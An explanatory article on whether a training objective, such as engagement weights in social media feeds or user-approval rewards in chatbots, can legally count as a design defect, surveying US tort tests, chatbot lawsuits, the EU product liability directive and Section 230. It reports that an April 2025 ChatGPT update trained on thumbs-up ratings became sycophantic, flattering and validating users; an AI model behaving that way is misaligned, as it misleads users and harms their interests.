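# Can a training objective itself count as the defect that caused harm?

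## What a training objective is and what would have to be proved

A training objective is the quantity that engineers set a machine-learning system to increase or reduce. In a video app, it may be the minutes people spend watching; in a chatbot, a score that represents how much people like a reply. Engineers choose the quantity rather than writing out the behaviour they want line by line, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system to increase or reduce that quantity.

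Very large numbers of people use two kinds of product trained with such objectives. Recommender systems choose and order the posts or videos in a feed, and companies commonly tune them to raise engagement, meaning use as measured by clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which companies train partly on user approval, meaning signs that a person liked a reply, such as a thumbs-up.

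When one of these products harms someone, the complaint usually concerns a particular post or reply, but some lawyers now target the product's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in one such case. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the plaintiff's lawyers attacked the design of Instagram and YouTube, including infinite scroll and autoplay, rather than the posts the plaintiff saw. A training objective is more abstract than infinite scroll, and users never see it. It is far from obvious that a number a company chose to maximise can legally count as a product defect.

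### How an objective becomes behaviour

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain the mechanism with an imaginary video app. A video plays when the user opens the app, and the user either swipes it away or watches to the end, when another begins. A designer could write the rule for choosing the next video by hand, such as showing recent videos on the topic the user most often finishes. The recommendations would get boring and would never include new topics the user might like. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that received higher rewards. The designer then picks only the reward, and Gilbert and colleagues call total watch-time a natural choice. The algorithm recommends a video, records the minutes watched, adjusts its rule and repeats. This produces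 a detailed policy for choosing videos that no person wrote.

Watch-time here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of what they or their users want. Designers have little choice but to use proxies because, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) points out, a goal such as "maximize happiness" typically has no direct measurement. But a system can increase the proxy without serving the goal behind it.

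The gap between engagement and what people say they value can be measured. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the stated values of 715 X users with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that fitted them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking counts those replies as interest. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished what tends to draw engagement from what they thought an ideal feed should put first. These findings are good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they value, but they are not yet evidence of injury, and survey answers are themselves only a proxy for what people value.

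Any argument about blame has to keep four things apart:

- The objective is the quantity itself, such as watch-time.
- The data are the records that the system learned from: who watched what, and for how long.
- The trained system is what comes out of the process, a mass of numerical parameters that turns a viewing history into a next video.
- A single output is the one video that played last night.

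The training objective, the data and the code can each be at fault without the others. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a person starts watching violent extremist videos and the system then learns to offer that person little else. One answer blames the objective, since a system built to raise watch-time will show whatever keeps the viewer watching. Another blames the data, which came from the viewer's own choices. The code alone may not show which is at fault. When X published part of its code, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the training data and the final model were missing, so either could contain a bias that the published code would not reveal.

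### Feeds, where the objective runs on every visit

A typical feed ranks posts in two steps. A trained model first predicts how likely each user is to click, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each post. A formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the ranking objective, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed. The predictions come from training, but people at the company set the weights, which the formula applies each time it ranks a new batch of posts. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

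An invented example with two posts shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the model makes the following predictions for one user. "Worth my time" is the chance that the user would describe the post that way if asked.

| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 5, 0 | Score with weights 1, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

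With a weight of 1 on clicks and 5 on comments, post A scores 0.80 and post B scores 0.30. Adding a weight of 2 on "worth my time" raises A to 1.20 and B to 1.50, so B now ranks first. Only the objective has changed; the posts and the predictions about the user are the same. B overtakes A only if the new weight exceeds 1.25.

Real feeds have many more terms. X published its current weights in August 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one outsider's reading of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post minus 234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take the action, not the number of other people who have taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.

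Companies do change weights to change behaviour. From 2017, Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. The company's researchers then linked posts that drew many angry reactions to misinformation and toxic content. Cutting the weight of "angry" limited the spread of such posts, as *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts, and Facebook eventually set it to zero. Outside researchers have tried a similar change. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users re-ranked their own feeds by the values they wanted to see, and the new order did not correlate with the engagement-based order.

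### Chatbots, where the objective has finished before the user types

A chatbot's objective takes effect earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Engineers take a base model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate every response at this scale, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its score as a reward signal. Preference training means adjusting a language model in this way towards replies that people or a reward model rate higher.

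OpenAI combines several training signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weighting shapes the result. That mixture is the closest thing a chatbot has to the ranking weights of a feed. But in ordinary use, a chatbot does not compute a reward score while someone is chatting. Its parameters are already fixed, and the objective affects its answers only through the tendencies it learned in training.

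*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) treats engagement feeds and flattering chatbots as the same failure, the optimisation of an objective that leaves too much out. That diagnosis may well be right, though the paper argues for it without testing it. But the two products differ greatly in what it takes to prove an objective's effect. Anyone with a feed's code and predictions can change a weight, rank the same posts again and immediately see which posts move. Finding out what a chatbot would have been like under another objective requires training another chatbot.

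### Why a claimant would aim at the objective

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter, agree with and validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first responded on the Sunday night by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The edit quickly reduced the sycophancy but did not change the trained model. On the Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

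A company can patch a faulty output by removing a post or blocking a phrase, but a faulty objective affects every user and may keep producing new faulty outputs that no filter was built to catch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, so deleting one bad reply would have helped only one person.

This also makes the objective a candidate for a design defect, which is a fault in a product's plan and so in every unit. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) contrasts a design defect with a manufacturing defect, where one item comes out wrong because the maker departed from the normal process. If a model's makers rewarded it for pleasing people, a flattering reply looks much more like a result of the plan than a departure from it. No two people see the same personalised feed, so the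 objective may be one of the few things that all the "units" share. This doesn't show that the objective harms everyone it reaches, since the same weights can bring one user recipes and another diet videos.

### The four links

A claimant who wants to blame the objective has to prove four things, and evidence for one of them seldom does for the next.

1. What the objective was. A general statement that a company "maximises engagement" will not do, because the harm happened under particular weights on particular dates. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an individual's running commentary on X's code, lists five successive weights for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from minus 43.2 to minus 55.72. Gilbert and colleagues propose that companies keep "Reward Reports", living documents that record what a system optimises and why.

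2. That the objective produced the behaviour, and not the data or some other design choice. OpenAI's April update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. X offers something closer to an admission. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company had given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts to counter this. The published code, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reads it, adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the boost fourfold. An insider who blames one term of the sum is valuable to a claimant, but Bier was defending a fix, and Engadget's writer had not noticed the improvement.

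3. That the behaviour caused the harm. A feed can be full of ragebait without making a given reader ill.

4. That a safer objective was available. Under a common test for design defects the claimant must show a reasonable alternative design, one that was safer and also feasible. In the two-post example the extra weight of 2 is such a proposal. It plainly changes the order of the posts; whether it makes anybody safer is a separate question, since "worth my time" does not measure injury.

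### The vocabulary of causation

Courts divide the third link into general causation, whether a thing can cause a type of harm, and specific causation, whether it caused that harm in a particular person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual that US federal judges use for scientific evidence, that epidemiology addresses general causation. It compares groups, and a raised risk in a group does not show which members became ill because of the exposure. The manual's current edition, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), adds that most such studies only observe people, because deliberately exposing them to a suspected poison would be unethical. Software companies, by contrast, routinely give different users different versions of a product. OpenAI did this before its April release, but it tracked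 ratings, preferences and usage, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Two main tests apply to causation in an individual case. A "but for" cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) defines a "substantial factor" for that state's juries as something that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial, though it need not be the only cause. Under the Council's companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person or event was also a substantial factor, so a company could not defend itself merely by pointing to a user's troubled home. The claimant must still show that causation is more likely than not, and the defendant wins if the probabilities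 are evenly balanced.

The "but for" and "substantial factor" tests usually give the same answer, because in California a factor is not substantial if the same harm would have occurred without it. They differ when there were several independent causes and each would have been enough alone. A strict "but for" test would let every defendant escape liability by pointing to the others, so California doesn't apply it in those cases. The state's Supreme Court chose the broader "substantial factor" test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a drowned 12-year-old in which the jury had found the defendants negligent but not the "proximate cause" of the death. The court disapproved the "but for" instruction partly because the word "proximate" led jurors to look for the cause nearest to the injury, which a training objective never is.

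A plaintiff has to prove that the defect caused the harm, not just that the product did. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the carmaker was entitled to have the jury consider whether the crash would have broken the driver's ankles even in a car without the alleged defect. For a feed, then, the comparison is with the same feed trained on a different objective, not with life without the app.

The two posts show how awkward that comparison can be. Suppose the claimant says the fault was the weight of 5 on comments. With that weight set to zero, A still comes first on clicks alone, by 0.30 to 0.20, and it would also have come first on comments alone. California sets aside the "but for" test when each of two causes would have been enough without the other, but that rule developed around situations such as exposure to several manufacturers' asbestos, and whether it extends to two terms in one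 company's objective is an open question. The claimant might do better to argue that the fault was leaving out "worth my time". Including it with a weight of 1 would still have left A first, by 1.00 to 0.90, but a weight of 2 would have moved A to second place. Even there, the user may well have seen it anyway.

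## How the legal tests for a defective design apply to an objective

The claimant in the two-post example could complain that the company weighted comments too heavily or that it left out "worth my time". Whether either choice is a defect depends on the court's test, which varies among US states. Courts developed these tests for products such as cars, water heaters and industrial machinery, so each must be adapted somewhat to apply to a training objective.

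### What each test asks

California recognises two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

The consumer expectations test concerns how a product performs, so it doesn't matter that hardly anyone has expectations about a ranking weight. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, an example the court gave in *Soule*, even if they don't understand the fuel system. Likewise, a parent who doesn't know what a reward model is can expect a chatbot not to encourage a child's suicide plans. The claim then depends on the chatbot's behaviour, and the objective only helps to explain that behaviour. *Soule* also reserves the test for cases that jurors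 can decide from everyday experience, and an argument about weights nearly always needs experts. SCOCAblog contends that no user expects a social media product to be addictive. That was probably truer in 2010 than it is now, and a claim based on expectations weakens as the danger becomes better known.

California's other test, known as risk-benefit or risk-utility, weighs a design's benefits against its dangers, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The test suits an objective fairly well, because the objective's weights already express a trade-off in numbers. *Barker* also shifts the burden of proof. The claimant must first show that the design caused the injury, which may be the hardest part when the design is an objective. The maker then has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker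 holds most of the technical evidence, which is even more true of a company that has tried dozens of weightings on its own users and published none of the results.

Many other states look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant therefore has to propose a change definite enough for an expert to test, such as the extra weight in the two-post example. "Optimise less for engagement" is too vague to test. For the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, the previous version was an existing alternative, but that doesn't establish that it would have spared a particular user harm.

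The Restatement's commentary allows that some designs, such as an exploding cigar, may be so unreasonable that the claimant need not propose an alternative design. An objective that gave a video app extra reward for every minute a child watched after midnight might qualify. Ordinary engagement ranking almost certainly would not, because it also helps people find things they want.

Negligence differs from all of these tests because it judges the maker's conduct instead of the product. The claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. An objective raises few conceptual problems here because identifiable people chose it, usually after discussion, and could have chosen another. However, a careful company can win even if its objective turned out badly, while under strict liability its care is no defence. Lawyers often plead both. Tech Justice Law's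 *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, alleges design defect under both strict product liability and negligence.

### Three readings of an objective

All of this leaves open what an objective is in relation to the product. A court could read it in three ways:

- as part of the design, like the formula of a medicine, in which case it can be the defect;
- as part of the manufacturing process, like the temperature of a factory oven, in which case it can cause a defect but cannot be one;
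- as evidence of what the maker knew and chose.

The comparison with manufacturing has some appeal because training is an automatic procedure that turns raw material into the finished article people use. Under the Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A claimant might welcome this test. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to flatter people, so every copy of the April model arguably departed from its intended design, and proving a manufacturing defect does not require offering an alternative design.

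It is hard to identify a chatbot's intended design. An oven temperature is wrong if it differs from the one in the recipe. For a chatbot, the recipe would have to be something like the company's published statement of how its model should behave, and such statements are often too general to measure a reply against. The training procedure also did not malfunction. It raised the score that engineers had set it to raise, so the natural place to look for the fault is in how they specified that score.

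Gilbert and colleagues took a similar view in 2022, before any of the chatbot lawsuits. They argued that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning come from how the task is initially specified, so someone has to examine the design in advance. Their proposed Reward Reports would record which kinds of feedback the designers included, which performance measures they considered, why they chose the ones they did, and when they would revisit the choice. The reports were meant partly to make design choices "contestable through litigation". A claimant could use such a report as a blueprint of the product and a record of the maker's reasoning. A company's lawyers would see that too, which is a reason to doubt that many companies would write candid reports voluntarily.

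The easiest approach for a court is to treat the objective as evidence of how a defect arose. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal over the Pinto, Ford's objective was a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and sold for no more than $2,000. The defects were the position of the fuel tank and the weak structure around it, which let the Pinto catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The weight and price limits helped to explain why Ford built the car that way, but nobody had to argue that the limits themselves were defects, because the claimants could point to the tank and the structure around it.

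### The objection that nobody receives the objective

The best argument against calling an objective a defect is that the objective never reaches the user. Product liability concerns things that a maker puts into circulation. When a company releases a chatbot, it puts the model into circulation, but the reward signals stay on its training machines.

One reply is that a design defect is by definition a fault in the plan, and design law has always judged plans that users never receive. For example, courts ask whether a car's drawings or a pill's formula were good, even though the driver and the patient never receive them.

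This is a good reply, but it proves less than it seems to, because an objective determines less about the finished product than a drawing does. Two teams that train on the same objective with different data may produce quite different models, whereas two factories that build from the same drawing produce the same car. In that respect, a chatbot's reward is closer to Ford's 2,000-pound weight limit than to the drawing of the fuel tank.

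A feed's ranking objective is much more like the drawing. Given the same predictions, the same weights always produce the same order, and the formula runs inside the product each time someone opens the app. Like a thermostat's wiring, the weights are a working part of the product even though users don't see them, so a claimant can argue that this part was badly designed. The models that supply the predictions were trained earlier on a separate objective, predicting accurately whether someone will click, which doesn't run live in the product. Few claimants would attack that objective, since the problem starts with how the company uses the predictions.

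A claimant suing over a chatbot usually does better to name the trained tendency as the defect and the objective as its cause. The pending cases broadly do this. In February 2026 a Superior Court of California judge in San Francisco coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the National Law Review, the twelve suits attack ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and its lack of safety features. Another suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges a conflict between engagement-driven design and safety protocols, though Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* notes that the court had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation.

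The National Law Review reports that AI developers may argue that the usual tests do not fit, because nobody can trace a given output to any "specific, pinpointable programming". Treating the objective as the defect partly answers this argument, because a reward signal is specific and somebody wrote it down, even if no engineer can trace a particular sentence to it. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, a commentary on the Meta verdicts, also says that a claimant must identify a specific defect, but in the chatbot case it discusses, the suggested defect is the lack of any mechanism for refusing to give legal advice. A missing safeguard is easier to describe to a jury than a bad reward, and probably easier to prove, so many claimants will rely mainly on it rather than on the objective.

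Legal responsibility for what a model writes still depends heavily on the technical details of its design, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage particular investments in safety. A rule that treated every use of user ratings as a defect would serve that aim poorly, because developers also use ratings to make models more helpful.

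### Is software a product at all?

Strict liability applies only to products, so a claimant in the United States may lose before a judge looks at the objective. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other items, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was a service, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She relied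 partly on an earlier Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

The judge listed these alleged defects in the app, as distinct from its expression: the failure to check users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the human mannerisms programmed into the characters and users' inability to exclude indecent content. None of these is a training objective. An objective seems to belong with them because it is an engineering choice, but a chatbot's reward scores words, and a fault in it shows up only as more words of a certain kind. A company would therefore say that the claimant was complaining about expression. The judge's partial answer was that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning could extend to an objective, but no one asked her to apply it to one.

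She also let the negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. That part of the ruling does not depend on the app being a product. The whole order assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, so it established no facts about the app. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, treats the ruling as extending to chatbots the approach that courts had taken to social media features. Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, and thought such early wins might offer claimants "false hope". According to scenarica, in *The warning label*, the case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling, so other judges do not have to follow it.

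California courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. The judge in the *K.G.M.* case against Meta and Google saw the platforms as services and rejected the product claims, so the jury considered only negligence. She also thought neither of the state's design tests worked when everyone uses social media differently. In *Neville v. Snap*, brought by families of young people who died from fentanyl bought through Snapchat, another Los Angeles judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. The federal court handling the parallel social media cases considered each feature separately and accepted that some features could count as products. A fourth court found Facebook "more akin to a service" but, according to the *Garcia* order, did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms might be products.

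SCOCAblog argues that California should extend strict liability to platform features, and lists recommendation algorithms first. It answers the objection about personalisation by comparing these features to a hammer, which remains a product whether the buyer uses it to build a house or hang a picture. The comparison works better for the ranking objective than for most features, because the weights can be identical for every user. The article is less convincing when it claims that, without strict liability, companies would have no incentive to make their products less addictive. The jury in *K.G.M.* had just held two of them liable for negligence.

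### The AI LEAD Act

A bill now before the US Senate, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would settle several of these questions by statute. Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, and its definition covers software that uses machine learning to make recommendations, so it would apply to feeds as well as chatbots. "Design" would include the selection of training data, training, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the result. That list does not include objectives, but it would be hard to argue that the design includes training without including its goal.

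To show that a design was defective, a claimant would have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's wording here is almost the same as the Restatement's. As drafted, this requirement applies to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A separate provision makes developers strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, and it does not repeat the requirement. Courts would have to decide whether a claimant could avoid proposing an alternative by suing under strict liability instead. They would also have to assess the design "at the time of sale or distribution", which is awkward to apply to a feed whose weights may change every few weeks.

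The bill has made little progress. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction. PolicyRisk records two more cosponsors in March 2026 and no votes. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Meanwhile rival proposals have appeared:

- Hawley announced a separate bill in September 2026 that would make AI firms liable for reckless design, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. At the hearing that followed, the law professor Paul Ohm said that existing state tort law could already support claims, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.
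- Another Senate draft, described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws.
- A House Democrat's draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

### The European Union's new rules

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, expressly includes software as a product. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) add that this applies whether people run the software on a device or use it through the cloud. Information is not a product, so a program that ranks posts can be a defective product but the posts themselves cannot. A chatbot's reply is harder to classify because it looks like information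 but software produced it.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The same test covers every kind of defect, so a European court need not decide whether training is design or manufacture. It must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and technical features, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so it is a poor defence that the manufacturer never instructed the product to behave that way. The claimant need not prove a reasonable alternative design, but under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

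Article 9 addresses the company's control of the evidence. A claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. Ranking weights and reward definitions are obvious things to request. Under the recitals, the company may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds.

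Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant rebuts them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
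| The claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind typical of it | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for technically complex cases could matter most for an objective. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that the claimant need not explain how the system's characteristics make proof difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The presumption about typical damage will probably help someone whose chatbot encouraged self-harm more than someone who became depressed while using a feed, because depression has many other common causes. Article 6 does cover medically recognised damage to psychological health.

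A company escapes liability under Article 11 if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although Article 18 lets member states remove this defence for some types of product. It cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after release if the cause was software within its control, including an update. This rule suits a feed better than the AI LEAD Act's "time of sale" does, because a feed keeps changing after release.

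According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and claimants will sue under those laws. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so every feed and chatbot already in use would at first seem to be exempt from the new one.

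But the maker of an old product can bring it under the new law by modifying it substantially, and an update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must create, change or increase a hazard. Changing one weight from 5 to 6 would rarely meet this test, but rebuilding a feed of friends' posts to maximise watch-time might. The change of objective would then itself bring the product under the new law.

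## When US law on publishers and speech blocks a claim against an objective

A claimant who could satisfy every test for a design defect might still lose in the United States, because a federal statute protects online services from many claims about material their users post. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California applied that statute to an engagement objective in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, the multidistrict litigation that gathers the federal social media cases before one judge. Hundreds of children and adolescents had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. One alleged defect was, in her summary, "use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement". She ruled that the statute barred this part of the claim, so she never had to decide whether using algorithms this way was a defect.

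The statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Before Congress passed it, a website that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, while a site that removed nothing was safer. Section 230 ended that perverse incentive by forbidding courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies it through a test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). Section 230 bars a claim if:

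1. the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which every social media company does;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
3. the information came from another "information content provider", such as a user.

Most of the argument is about publishing. Judges look at the duty the company allegedly broke, not the claim's label, so calling a feed a product does not by itself help the plaintiff. But a company does not win just because somebody's post was one cause of the harm. Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked whether the company could have met its duty without changing how it published its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), for example, parents whose children had died in a high-speed crash could sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because Snap could have removed the filter without changing anyone's posts.

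The MDL claimants argued that their complaint about algorithms fell within this gap. They said they objected to the algorithms' purpose, which they called automated "attention farming", and not to any particular content, none of which they wanted changed. They alleged that TikTok relied less on a video's subject than on how long the user was likely to watch it, because TikTok aimed to maximise children's use of the app.

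This argument is aimed almost entirely at a training objective, and the judge rejected it. She held that nothing in Section 230 limits its protection to companies that publish to inform people. If it did, any website that made money by keeping its readers interested would lose that protection. Whatever the companies intended, they carried it out through "conduct that is identical to publishing", and the only remedy the claimants had suggested was to change what the companies showed to whom.

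That last point creates a problem for anyone trying to prove that an objective is defective. In the two-post example, the claimant would show that an extra weight on "worth my time" puts post B ahead of post A. This supports the design-defect claim, but it also shows that the company could have met its duty only by putting a different post first. The more an alternative objective improves the feed, the more it looks like a change in publishing. An alternative that left every post where it was would easily pass the judge's test, but it wouldn't protect anyone.

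### What the 2023 ruling left standing

Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for either side on the whole complaint and went through the alleged defects one by one.

| Alleged defect | Does Section 230 bar it? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tools for users to limit their own time | No | The company can still publish as much as before |
| No default limits on time, or blocks at night | Yes | The company would have to publish less |
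| Endless feeds and autoplay | Yes | The company would have to publish less |
| Weak parental controls; accounts that are hard to delete | No | The remedy does not affect anyone's posts |
| Weak age checks | No | The company could use a child's age to notify parents |
| Appearance-altering photo filters | No | A child can suffer harm from the altered picture without posting it |
| Poor tools for reporting child abuse material | No | The company can respond without removing posts, such as by telling the authorities |
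| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Yes | Profiles are users' content, and recommending them is publishing |
| Notifications about other users' posts, timed to increase use | Yes | Alerting people to users' content is publishing |
| Algorithms that promote addictive engagement | Yes | The company would have to change what it shows, when and to whom |

The distinction can be very fine. In the order, Section 230 protects a company that fails to switch on a teenager's timer by default, but not one that fails to offer a timer at all. Yet the judge later listed default limits among the defect claims that had survived.

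She also let the claimants argue that the companies should have warned users about any of the alleged defects, including those they could not sue over directly. A warning does not change the feed, so this theory gives claimants an indirect way to challenge an objective. Under this theory, a company may rank posts as it likes but must tell users if its own research shows that the ranking harms them. In a later ruling, she expressed scepticism about such theories but allowed them to continue "for now".

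Appeal judges have since narrowed the list. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision of 3 November, a woman blamed Instagram for exposing her to sex traffickers. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims about missing age and identity checks and missing warnings. It allowed only her claim that the tools for reporting trafficking were inadequate. The warnings she wanted were about criminals who might use the app, so a claim that the company failed to warn about the effects of its own ranking might still succeed.

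State courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge on these questions. Infinite scroll and autoplay were at issue in *K.G.M.*, although Gonzalez Rogers had excluded both.

### Whose words are a recommendation?

Her ruling on algorithms followed two appeal decisions from 2019. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a man died after buying heroin from someone he met through a site that used machine learning to recommend discussion groups. The Ninth Circuit treated such recommendations as publishing because they were "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". In *Force v. Facebook*, the Second Circuit, based in New York, rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had promoted terrorist content to users whose data suggested an interest in it. Judge Robert Katzmann partly dissented, and critics of the broad reading have relied on his opinion since.

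The Third Circuit took another view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encourage people to choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The Supreme Court had already said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to select and order users' posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own expression and not protected by Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provides.

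The reasoning in *Anderson* is somewhat hasty. A newspaper expresses something about itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the letters are still the readers' words. *Moody* concerned state laws restricting moderation and did not discuss Section 230. Even a judge sympathetic to *Anderson* has acknowledged that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whether it is the company's own content under Section 230.

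On 10 April 2026, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took a third approach in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), unanimously letting the state pursue Meta over Instagram's effect on children. It held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it both seeks to hold the company liable for disseminating information and blames the harm on what that information contains. The state alleged that infinite scroll, autoplay, disappearing posts and the strategic timing of rewards such as "likes" kept children on Instagram for longer whatever they were looking at, so the claim was "indifferent as to the content published". The court added that the use of algorithms in publishing does not by itself bring a claim within Section 230, and said it was "not persuaded" by the MDL ruling.

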